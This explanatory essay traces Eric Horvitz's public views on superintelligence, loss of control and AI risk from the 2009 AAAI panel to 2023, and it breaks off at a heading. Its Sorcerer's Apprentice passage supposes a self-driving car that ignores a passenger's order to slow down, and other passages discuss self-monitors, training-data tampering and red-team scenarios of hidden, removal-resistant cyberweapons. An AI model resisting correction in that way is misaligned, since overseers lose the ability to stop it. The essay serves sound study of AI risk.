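# Eric Horvitz on superintelligence, loss of control and existential risk, 2009 to 2026

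## What did Horvitz and the 2009 Asilomar panel conclude about superintelligence?

Eric Horvitz is an American computer scientist with a medical degree. He studies how people and machines should make decisions with uncertain information and limited time and computing power. From 2007 to 2009 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers. He later directed Microsoft Research and then became Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Microsoft credits him with founding Aether, its internal committee on AI and ethics, and with establishing the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. Since 2008 he has taken part in the debate over whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival.

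Much of that debate is about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, quoted the argument in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He popularised the word "singularity" for a predicted point at which smarter-than-human machines change the world too fast for people to foresee or follow.

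Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If it is not, the result may be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, direct or stop an AI system. Loss of control becomes an existential risk if it could end in human extinction or in permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. An intelligence explosion and loss of control are separate ideas, though writers often confuse them. People could lose control of a system that never improved itself, for instance because they had come to depend on it.

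### The panel and its meeting

In 2008 Horvitz, as AAAI president, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, among them Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. Their remit named Good and Vinge and included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The members worked in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe's subgroup covered the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law.

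After some months of email and telephone calls, the panel's members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They gave a public briefing in July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. The programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists Tambe and Waltz among the six speakers who joined the co-chairs. It does not list McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with control.

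Asilomar was a deliberate choice. In 1975 molecular biologists had met there to discuss recombinant DNA, the new ability to move genetic material between organisms, after halting some of their own experiments for fear of biohazards. Their meeting led to guidelines under which research continued. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report they issued that August, accepted the comparison up to a point. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write something as crisp and digestible as the 1975 report. (They also admitted that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place to sit and reflect.)

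But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced an urgent problem in a fast-moving field during a moratorium. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the co-chairs cited a book and a forthcoming film, both called *The Singularity Is Near*. The panel's calm therefore depended partly on its judgement of how fast AI was progressing.

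### The interim report

Horvitz and Selman wrote the report as chairs, summarizing the group's views and attributing them to "the panel", "panelists" or "some panelists". Horvitz put his name to the summary but did not set out a position of his own in it, so quoting its findings as his personal estimate of the danger would be a mistake.

The panel's main finding on superintelligence, stated in a single sentence, was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The co-chairs gave no probability or timeframe. They treated hopes of utopia, such as those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and fears of catastrophe, such as those in films about robot revolts, as versions of the same "radical" outlook. They thought the public, novelists and futurists focused on such outcomes and overlooked the ordinary problems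 of putting AI to use.

Panelists nevertheless agreed that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verification here means checking, ideally by proof, that a system will stay within specified limits. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take. They thought such technical work would give a clearer idea of how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

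The same subgroup advised AI scientists to reach out to the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Scientists were to share the rationale for their "overall comfort", explain the promise of AI and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. This advice is hard to square with the call for a better definition. Some panelists thought the field had yet to define an intelligence explosion or study how likely one might be. One can hold a low estimate and still want to refine it, but the panel proposed to reassure the public before that research was done.

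Horvitz and Selman described the shorter-term problems as potential "rough edges" where AI science meets society, a phrase Horvitz has used ever since. One was privacy. Another was the handover of control between an automated system and a person, which they thought would go better if machines could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. The subgroup on ethics and law considered liability for the costly, unforeseen behaviour of autonomous systems, and the effect on people of machines that appear to care but feel nothing.

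The panel's most concrete warning was about malicious use. Criminals, organisations or hostile governments might build malware that learns about a person over a long period, through many channels, and then acts in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but they recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The panel was therefore willing to prepare for a harm nobody had yet observed, if its members could picture how it would happen. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said of such malware, "If we could do it, they could", in *Smart machines*, a *New Scientist* article by the journalist MacGregor Campbell (2009).

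Later critics have quoted the report selectively. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) uses the panel's conclusion as an example of experts dismissing the danger, and likens the influence of such views to that of climate-change denial. Its quotation stops just before the word "Nevertheless", and leaving out what follows makes the panel look more dismissive than it was. The sceptical sentence and the advice on outreach are in the report, however, as the critics say.

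### Horvitz in his own words

Horvitz was more pointed when John Markoff interviewed him for The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), published a month before the interim report. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and he thought their ideas echoed the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. He thought something new had happened in the past five to eight years, and that AI researchers would sooner or later have to make some sort of assessment, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines.

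In these remarks about believers in the singularity, Horvitz explained why he thought the idea had caught on and why his profession had to respond, but he did not argue that Good's reasoning fails. Elsewhere in the interview he sounded less dismissive. He told Markoff that the panel wanted to guide research so that it improved society and did not lead to a technological catastrophe, and Markoff gave the example of doing some work in a high-security laboratory. He told Campbell that people were close to creating systems too complex and opaque for them to understand. That worry did not depend on superintelligence, because it concerned machines his colleagues were already building.

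Markoff's article also reads as more anxious than the report. He described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" and said they were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of control. But he noted that they generally discounted the idea of highly centralised superintelligences. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told him that scientists should engage the public before the two sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food.

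Horvitz's personal opinion in this period is clearest in a public radio interview that readers were discussing online by January 2011. The reporter had seen one of his virtual receptionists, a program that greets visitors and talks with them. Horvitz doubted that such a program could ever lead to something that takes over the world. He said that was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. When the reporter asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, Horvitz answered, "Well, no." He said there was a mix of views and added, "I have mixed feelings myself."

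The two answers are compatible. A kite will not turn into an airliner by itself, but engineers did get from simple flying machines to the 747 within a lifetime. The comparison is an argument against the idea that existing programs might wake up and improve themselves, but a much weaker one against the idea that people could build a far more capable machine through long, deliberate effort. Horvitz's "mixed feelings" suggest that he saw this. They are also less reassuring than the "overall comfort" that he and Selman had attributed to scientists in 2009.

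### The missing rationale

Horvitz and Selman advised scientists to explain why they were comfortable, but did not write that explanation down themselves. This is the most serious objection to the report, because readers learn that the experts were sceptical but get almost nothing they can use to check whether that scepticism was justified.

Part of the panel's reasoning can be pieced together. Progress in AI had been disappointing, and Campbell reported from the July briefing that most members doubted an intelligence explosion would come in the foreseeable future because no existing project looked likely to lead to systems that could improve themselves. These are reasons to think an explosion was not imminent, but they don't show that it was unlikely in the long term, which was the period the panel had set out to consider. Campbell also reported that the members unanimously agreed human-level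 AI was possible in principle, and that their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Given that range, the panel needed to publish more argument to justify its members' shared feeling of comfort.

A fuller report might have provided it, but the 2009 document was explicitly an interim one. When it was reprinted in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), the abstract still carried the line that the final report had not yet been issued. The reprint came with two replies. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the panel's members kept to a narrow idea of AI because they were disappointed that no breakthrough had come. He thought one might well come soon, mentioned deep learning as promising, and warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge,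 who was friendlier, agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important, and said that talk of the singularity was only in part about avoiding disaster.

McAllester, who chaired the panel's subgroup on control and was best placed to know the basis for the report's skepticism, also dissented from it. Around the start of 2011, a member of the public emailed him to ask whether anyone had made progress in sharing the rationale. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades "should not be dismissed" and was trying his very hardest to make it happen. He offered no rationale for the panel's view. The report may still have described the majority's opinion accurately, since "overall" skepticism leaves room for a minority. *AI Safety* (McAllester, 2024), a set of lecture slides for his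 deep learning course, begins with the 2023 open letter that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Selman later changed his view publicly. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a slide presentation from about five years after the panel, he recalled its general sentiment as favouring careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action". The panel had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. By then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

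He gave machine perception as the main cause. For decades researchers had built methods for reasoning and planning that assumed something else would supply the system with sight and hearing. Deep neural networks had now begun to do so, and all those older methods became useful at once. The core ideas behind the networks dated from the 1980s but had needed far more data and computing power. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks altogether. If so, the panel's judgement about speed was proved wrong within a few years, in an area where its members were the experts.

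Selman later put the matter more strongly. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said of catastrophic or existential risk from AI, "I'm quite certain it's not zero", and argued that even a small probability deserved serious work when the stakes were so high. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he called the existential threat real, though he was unsure how near it was. As he remembered it, the consensus in 2008 was that it was "almost too early to worry", and he still thought that worrying then would have been premature.

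Selman's recollection makes the panel look better than its interim report does. "Too early" is a claim about timing, so a group that held it could change its mind as AI improved without admitting an error. The phrase in the interim report is "low likelihood", with no date attached. Campbell's phrase about the foreseeable future suggests that many members did have timing in mind. If so, the report was careless about the point that mattered most. Selman was speaking for himself, and his change of mind isn't evidence that Horvitz changed his.

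### The 2014 memo

Horvitz's next substantial text was a memo he wrote alone, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). It framed the study he proposed to Stanford in early 2014, which would assess AI's effects on people and society every five years for a hundred years. The university accepted the proposal in June. The memo traces the idea to the AAAI panel, whose questions Horvitz thought too large for a single sitting, and again uses the phrase "rough edges". It lists 18 topics. Loss of control of AI systems is the fourteenth, between safety and the psychology of people's dealings with smart machines.

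Horvitz described the fear in more detail than the 2009 report had. The fear was that superintelligences might arise that do not act as humans wish, and that they might threaten humanity. They might emerge through slow, insidious refinement or through a faster run towards a singularity. "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" he asked. If so, he wanted to know how they might come about and what people could do beforehand to make them less likely. He also asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, a subject he returned to in an October 2015 article. In discussing safety, he connected the panel's earlier recommendation to this fear. He said that better ways of specifying and verifying what autonomous systems do, and systems that know when to ask a person for help, would be relevant to concerns about loss of control.

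In 2009 the panel had wanted to tell the public that these outcomes were unlikely. Five years later Horvitz asked whether they were possible and gave no estimate. His position was more open, but he did not seem alarmed. He attributed the speculation to "some" and did not endorse it himself. He expected that delays in putting useful AI to work, which he said were already causing deaths in healthcare, would "likely continue to outweigh" people's concerns. Under the heading of communication, he asked whether anxiety about losing control, which some considered premature or mistaken, might slow or shut down important research.

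The memo gives two reasons for studying loss of control. Research might guide efforts to prevent the feared outcomes, or it might calm people by showing that those outcomes could not happen. Only the first reason depends on the danger being real, and Horvitz wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He did not say which result he expected.

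## Why did he say in 2015 that people would not lose control of AI?

In January 2015 Horvitz answered a question he had left open in his AI100 memo the year before, whether people would lose control of AI. In a video marking the Feigenbaum Prize, which AAAI had given him for his research, he mentioned long-term concerns "that we lose control of certain kinds of intelligences" and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reported the remark alongside its own interview.

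Horvitz thought people would be "very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems" and would end up with great benefits from machine intelligence. He gave little ground for expecting such care. He did not claim that machines would stay too weak to escape control, and the BBC reported that he thought they might even achieve consciousness. He also predicted that AI would be the "next if not last enduring competitive battlefield" for the big technology companies, with Cortana, Siri and Google Now already competing to be the best assistant. Companies in a race have a motive to release a system before they have finished checking it, and Horvitz did not discuss whether this might weaken the care he was counting on.

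The one worry he raised with the BBC was privacy, because AI systems could infer more and more about people by "weaving together" the data they leave behind. He thought AI could also offer a remedy. A service might work out which data it most needed, and promise each user that the chance of anyone ever looking at a given query was one in 10,000. In an essay about the prize on Microsoft's research blog, he also wrote that systems that steer cars or control surgical robots would have to resist hackers and behave safely even in situations nobody had foreseen. He was optimistic that engineers could manage this, but wrote that "there is much work to be done".

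The press focused more on disagreement between well-known figures. Stephen Hawking had told the BBC a month earlier that thinking machines could "spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk had compared work on AI to "summoning the demon". HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* contrasted Horvitz's view with that of Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates. The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'* has a quotation in its headline that does not appear among the remarks quoted in the article. Horvitz had said that people would not lose control of AI, which is a different claim, because a loss of control might kill nobody and people could use AI they do control to kill on purpose.

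### Two versions of one article

On 26 January 2015, the Computing Community Consortium's blog published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post by Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who was then AAAI's president (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). They described the uses of AI in daily life and medicine, and observed that new technologies naturally generate "new anxieties". They also wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", which readers soon quoted on the forum LessWrong, in a thread now titled *(misleading title removed)*.

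That sentence is missing from the version they published in October in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) says that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judge the risks "very small and far in the future". Dietterich and Horvitz called for deeper study of how superintelligence, or anything else, might lead to "even temporary losses of control". If the study found a significant risk, they said, the field would have to adopt practices to neutralise or reduce it.

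The later version kept the low estimate, though with "even if" in front of it and no number, but changed the advice that went with it. Calling something science fiction gives readers little reason to study it, whereas a small risk of a very bad outcome is worth measuring. The change was limited, because the January version had already called for research on the risks of AI and said that nobody should put AI in control of dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave. Both versions are joint work, so neither the science fiction remark nor its removal can be attributed to Horvitz in particular.

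### The argument from complexity

In the video, Horvitz had relied on people being careful. In the October article, he and Dietterich also made an argument about the machines. They described an "intelligence chain reaction" that ends in Good's intelligence explosion, and wrote that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity sets on learning and reasoning. They made this argument in a single sentence, which they began by admitting that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work.

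Computational complexity is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. Suppose a designer faces *n* yes-or-no choices and can find the best combination only by trying them all. There are 2^*n* combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. If a machine can handle at most 50 choices, making it a thousand times faster raises the limit to about 60, and making it a million times faster raises it to about 70. A system that keeps multiplying its own speed can therefore handle only slightly larger problems of this kind.

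Michael Littman of Brown University had made a similar argument in the last week of January. Polhemus (2015) reported in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* that Littman evaluated "runaway intelligence" in light of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip, and NP-completeness. NP-complete problems are a large family of problems with no known fast general method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

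If they are right, no machine will ever find the best answer to every hard problem quickly, however clever it is. But Good's argument needs much less than that. It needs a machine that designs machines better than people do, and people work under the same limits. Nothing in complexity theory puts the ceiling anywhere near human ability. The limits mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, too. Finding the best settings for even a very small neural network is intractable in that sense, yet by 2015 engineers were training large ones well enough for phones to recognise speech. (This is not a complete escape, because for some problems even a rough answer is hard to guarantee.)

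So the argument supports diminishing returns, and the question is how fast they diminish. If each round of self-improvement brings half the gain of the round before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If each round brings nine-tenths of the previous gain, the total approaches ten times the first. Both totals are finite, but a tenfold gain might take a system well beyond its designers' abilities. Dietterich and Horvitz had no measurements to show which case was more realistic, and evidence could come only once AI systems were helping to build their successors. In their next sentence, they conceded that self-design and optimisation "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". Such a jump could be enough for people to lose control if it came faster than they could check the result.

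Dietterich was more dismissive when he spoke for himself. In a video that Communications of the ACM released with the article, he said there was no reason to expect intelligence to take off past some threshold, as if piling up enough "smartonium" could start a chain reaction. The narrator attributed the dismissal to both authors, but the words are Dietterich's. McAllester, the dissenter on the 2009 panel, had also used the image of a chain reaction, but for a possibility he took seriously.

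### Danger without superintelligence

Dietterich and Horvitz next described a danger to which the complexity argument does not apply. They imagined an autonomous system with access to equipment that can synthesise billions of biologically active molecules, to large weapons systems, or to a big share of the world's financial markets. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". The danger comes from what the system is connected to and from the lack of human oversight and failsafes (mechanisms that bring a system to a safe state when something goes wrong). For example, a trading program with no other skills could misread a price and sell on an enormous scale before anyone noticed.

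Someone can therefore be certain there will be no intelligence explosion and still have reason to fear losing control. It is also hard to defend describing every pathway to that loss as "far in the future", since this one requires only an ordinary program and a careless decision about what to connect it to.

Dietterich and Horvitz thought it more important for their colleagues to work on five nearer-term kinds of risk. The first was bugs. Engineers test the software in autopilots and spacecraft thoroughly, but no one yet knew how to guarantee the behaviour of a system that has learned from data. The second was cyberattacks, in which an adversary might change how a system behaves by tampering with its training data or with the preferences its designers had encoded. They called the third the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the tale of the apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot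 make it stop. The fourth, "shared autonomy", was the difficulty of passing control quickly between a person and a machine. They pointed to airline accidents in which pilots took over from an autopilot without clearly understanding the situation. The fifth was the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem with a self-driving car. A passenger tells it to get to the airport "as quickly as possible!" Taken literally, this means minimising travel time and ignoring everything else. A ten-mile trip takes twelve minutes at 50 mph and under five at 125 mph, so a car that obeyed literally would choose 125 mph, regardless of the danger to pedestrians. In the January version of the example, the car drove at 300 mph and ran people over. A programmer could add penalties for speeding and mounting the pavement, but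 would never finish listing what the car should avoid. Dietterich and Horvitz therefore wanted the system to work out what the passenger meant, judge whether most people would find the resulting behaviour "normal" or "reasonable", and stop and ask when unsure.

Dietterich and Horvitz thought many scenarios of out-of-control superintelligence were variations on this problem of badly given instructions. But in the tale they borrowed, the broom at first does exactly what the apprentice wanted, and the flood comes because he cannot stop the broom. A car whose only goal is to reach the airport sooner would likewise do better at that goal by ignoring a passenger who tells it to slow down. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that a system must "always be open for feedback", which would solve the problem, but they didn't explain how to keep it open when the feedback interferes with its task.

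Their other main remedy was self-monitoring, which they proposed to make systems robust, meaning able to behave acceptably in situations their designers did not foresee. One process inside the system would continually compare what the rest was doing with the designer's core intentions, and step in or raise an alarm if they diverged. In the car, a planner might choose 125 mph and the monitor would veto it. This works well for hazards someone has thought to describe, but for unforeseen ones the monitor needs a general account of what the designer intended, which is as hard to write as a correct instruction.

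### The critics on LessWrong

The contributor who opened the LessWrong thread made much the same complaint about the January version. The critic wrote that AI systems are notoriously bad at knowing when they have "lost the plot", and that monitoring themselves and understanding what counts as reasonable were hopelessly beyond the technology of the day. The main objection, though, was that Dietterich and Horvitz "don't really engage with the idea that superintelligence makes the control problem qualitatively harder". The critic suspected that they did not believe in superintelligence at all and instead pictured an endless series of slightly better Siris and Cortanas.

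The critic did not explain why control would become harder, but the remedies suggest a reason. A car can ask its passenger for directions because the passenger is a competent judge of driving. If a system understood its work far better than its overseers did, they might approve a harmful plan because they could not see what was wrong with it. The October article does not answer this objection. It cites *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the control problem, only as an example of prominent people's concerns.

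Others in the thread thought the criticism unfair. A commenter called jsteinhardt objected that the quotation stopped mid-paragraph and misrepresented the whole. The critic then agreed to add the missing text and change the title. Another commenter pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third people to sign an open letter organised that January by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

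*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and named the 2008–09 AAAI panel among the efforts that such considerations had motivated. Horvitz and Bart Selman signed the letter. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom did too, so the newspapers were contrasting men who had signed the same letter.

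By signing the letter, Horvitz showed that he took safety research seriously and was willing to appear beside people far more worried than he was. His signature is weak evidence of his views on superintelligence, because the letter does not mention the subject or estimate any danger. That is probably why people who disagreed could all sign it. The critic replied that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence. By October, Dietterich and Horvitz were at least calling for research on the subject.

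### Robustness and the long-term question after 2015

Over the next few years Horvitz talked much more about robustness than about superintelligence. He still discussed the long-term question, but how much he said depended heavily on his audience.

Horvitz said least about superintelligence and loss of control when he testified to Congress on 30 November 2016, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) listed him as interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a new organisation of companies and civil-society groups, but he told the senators that he was speaking for Microsoft. His written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), does not contain the word "superintelligence". His closest remark was that people had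 expressed fears of smart systems modifying "their own operating parameters and machinery". He counted this among several concerns that "frame directions for R&D" and did not discuss it further. None of his recommendations dealt with loss of control.

Horvitz wanted AI systems to be robust, because systems that work in a laboratory can meet "unknown unknowns" in the open world, situations their models don't represent. He listed control theory as one method. It is the mathematics of keeping a physical system within set bounds, and it can guarantee that the probability of failure stays below a chosen limit. He added that this guarantee holds only if the system's assumptions about the world are correct. Unknown unknowns violate those assumptions, so he also wanted failsafe design and systems that can respond sensibly when their models are incomplete.

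Three months later he organised a workshop at Arizona State University on how AI might go badly wrong, with the physicist Lawrence Krauss and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose staff took part, reports in *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes* that it ran from 24 to 26 February 2017 and drew researchers from several other existential-risk groups. Musk and Tallinn paid for it. Krauss recalled that some of the more pessimistic backers had found Horvitz's outlook too positive when planning began, about two years earlier.

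According to New Equipment Digest's *AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)* (2017), participants submitted worst-case scenarios as homework. Each had to be realistic and set five to 25 years ahead. For the chosen scenarios, a red team of about four experts presented the attack and a blue team tried to prevent it. One scenario was a cyberweapon that hides, resists removal and spreads beyond its target. The blue team argued that it would need so much computing power and communication that defenders could spot it. The red team thought attackers could disguise the activity, for instance behind an addictive video game, and the blue team did poorly.

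This was an attempt to trace how a catastrophe might come about and where people could interrupt it, which Horvitz had been asking for since 2014. The cases that New Equipment Digest reported, which also included manipulating the stock market and swaying elections, mostly involved people using AI as a weapon. They are closer to the 2009 panel's warning about malware than to a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control.

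That July he wrote *AI, People, and Society*, an editorial for the journal *Science* (Horvitz, 2017). He described fears of superintelligence as "echoing themes from age-old stories", but he also wanted conversations to bridge differences of opinion about it, with experts in verification, security and failsafe design taking part.

On a podcast by Microsoft Research (2017) that December, the host asked him about technologists who speak of summoning the demon. He replied, "I resonate with comments like that", and said he could follow the reasoning that if people learn to build minds like their own, they might build more powerful ones that could outwit them. He then said that many of the things people wanted to do in the short term to make AI safe "are aligned with" what would also make superintelligent systems safe, and added, "So, we're on the right track I think." He joked that if people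 could not solve the problems they should enjoy themselves while they could, but said he was optimistic that they would solve them.

If he was right about that, nobody had to choose between working on the near problem and working on the distant one. The claim is plausible for failsafes and for secure software, which any AI system will need. It is less plausible for methods that depend on a person to recognise bad behaviour. Horvitz did not say which measures he expected to carry over.

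On the same podcast he praised a biography of the Wright brothers and picked up the host's remark that aviation had gone from canvas on a beach to the Boeing 707 in 50 summers. He said AI still lacked a toddler's common sense, but he wondered whether another 50 summers might bring "a whole new world". He had meant his earlier comparison with the kite and the 747 to reassure people, but by 2017 he saw the history of flight as a reminder of how far people can get in a lifetime when they set out to.

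In March 2020 the host of another podcast, by Microsoft Research (2020) in India, asked him what people should be wary of, and mentioned the view that AI would "overpower and subsume the human race". Horvitz talked about biased data, harmful mistakes and unfair decisions on loans and education, but did not address that view. He said he and others were trying to "cool the jets" of enthusiasts who wanted to deploy AI without thinking through the consequences, which he again called "rough edges".

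## What did he say about AI risk after seeing GPT-4?

In the second half of 2022, OpenAI gave Microsoft confidential early access to GPT-4, a language model it released publicly in March 2023. Horvitz chaired Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics, whose leaders and engineers were responsible for looking for harm the model might do. He has given two dates for his first dealings with it. *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (Horvitz, 2023) places them in autumn 2022, while *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) mentions behaviour he had seen in internal studies in August 2022.

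While others tested GPT-4 for safety and fairness, Horvitz tried it on hard problems in medicine, education and the sciences. He wrote that it left him "awestruck". The improvement over GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, felt to him like a "phase transition", an abrupt change of state such as water freezing. He expected later models to make further jumps.

Horvitz used the image to convey wonder, but it also bears on risk, because sudden change is hard to prepare for. The 2009 panel had been calm partly because AI was progressing slowly and gracefully. He did not say whether GPT-4 made him reconsider that calm.

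He could also no longer explain how the most capable machines worked. He had become known for systems that reason by probability, in which every part has a defined meaning. In *Flourishing in the age of AI*, a later episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI, he recalled those years as a time when "we kind of understood everything about what we were doing". Neural networks now mystified him, which he found exciting. In 2009 he had warned that people were close to building systems too opaque for them to understand, and by his own account they had now built such systems.

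### The "Sparks" paper

In March 2023 Horvitz, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on their early experiments with GPT-4. They thought they had seen glimmers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level ability. Horvitz went through the findings with a Fortune journalist, Jessica Mathews, in *Microsoft’s chief scientific officer, one of the world’s leading A.I. experts* (2023). The model could draw and recognise images, although nobody had trained it on visual information. It could also prove, in Shakespearean verse, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. On the podcast he added a test of tact, in which the model gave good advice on calming a mother and an uncle who were arguing about vaccination over Thanksgiving dinner.

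The same model could not reliably multiply. It was also bad at backtracking, or returning to an earlier step to change it. A language model of that kind writes one word after another, so it may commit to an opening before it has worked out the ending. Horvitz called it "fabulously brilliant and embarrassingly stupid" and concluded that it was not really human-like. These were the limits of the one early model he had seen when he spoke about risk that spring.

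When Mathews pressed Horvitz on whether language models would lead to AGI, he was uncertain. He told her that a scientist who sees a spark will follow it, but that striking sparks from flint does not mean you can make anything that lasts.

### Two open letters

The same month the paper appeared, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on AI developers to stop work on the largest models for six months. Microsoft's leaders did not sign it, but Elon Musk did, as did Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz.

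Horvitz did sign a letter that 19 past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI issued in April. They asked governments to pay for research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and stop criminal uses. They wanted companies to give university researchers access to their models and be open about their safety work. The dangers they listed were errors, bias, loss of privacy, new tools for bad actors and the effect on jobs. They also encouraged study of longer-term effects, but did not mention superintelligence, loss of control or a pause.

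Selman signed both letters, so Horvitz's signature on this one doesn't show what he thought of a pause. The evidence for his view is his conversation with Mathews, which Fortune published on 30 April.

### The Fortune interview

Mathews asked whether large language models could be "existentially dangerous". Horvitz replied that he respected the people who had signed the pause letter and thought their concern reasonable, but he found the request "very ill-defined" and doubted that a pause was feasible. He asked what exactly should stop and why, and what would be lost by stopping, compared with investigating further and finding solutions. He said six months would not mean much anyway and thought the idea "more of a distraction", though he liked it as an expression of people's discomfort with the speed of AI development. He wanted "even an acceleration of research and development".

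She then asked what concerned him most and least. What worried him least, he said, were "science-fiction-centric notions" of an AI takeover, in which machines outsmart humans and leave them no escape. He added that some signers of the pause letter dwelt on such visions. He and Thomas Dietterich had made the comparison with science fiction in a joint post in January 2015, but this time he was speaking only for himself. He gave Mathews no argument for it and didn't repeat the one about computational complexity that he and Dietterich had made later in 2015.

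He was most concerned about people using AI for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation, which was already happening. Democracy depends on informed citizens, and he feared that systems able to mislead them on a large scale would erode it. He had worried about this for years. In January 2019 he showed some early deepfakes (convincing fake recordings) to Tony Hall, then director general of the BBC, and Hall had to sit down. Their meeting led to a project for certifying that nobody has altered a video between the camera and the viewer's screen. He expected that regulation would also be necessary.

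When Horvitz spoke of regulation, he mostly meant existing rules. Agencies responsible for road safety, housing and employment could apply theirs to AI, as they had to earlier forms of automation. That makes sense for a program that unfairly rejects tenants, but it is less clear which agency would deal with a danger that came from the model itself, before anyone had put it to a particular use.

Mathews asked Horvitz whether he understood how the models reached their conclusions. Horvitz said researchers had general ideas but not a deep understanding of every aspect: "No one does yet." Advocates of a pause agreed, but they thought people should stop scaling up the technology until they understood it, while Horvitz thought they should study it harder. The weakness in his answer is that "research and development" includes work that makes models more capable, which can widen the gap in understanding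 as fast as other work closes it. The case for a pause was also weak because, as Horvitz had pointed out, nobody had said what six months would achieve.

He also thought that laboratories could not find every fault alone. Microsoft had put its new Bing chatbot through what he called "incredible amounts of red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and he estimated that more than 120 people had worked on its safety. Even so, some early users talked to it for hours and found behaviour that the company's testers had missed. He regarded a limited, closely watched release as one of the best tests available. Such a release is a good way to find visible faults that engineers can then repair. But if people could no longer correct the system, discovering this after release would be too late. Horvitz had put that possibility at the bottom of his list of dangers, so his approach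 to testing was at least consistent with his ranking.

### 30 May 2023

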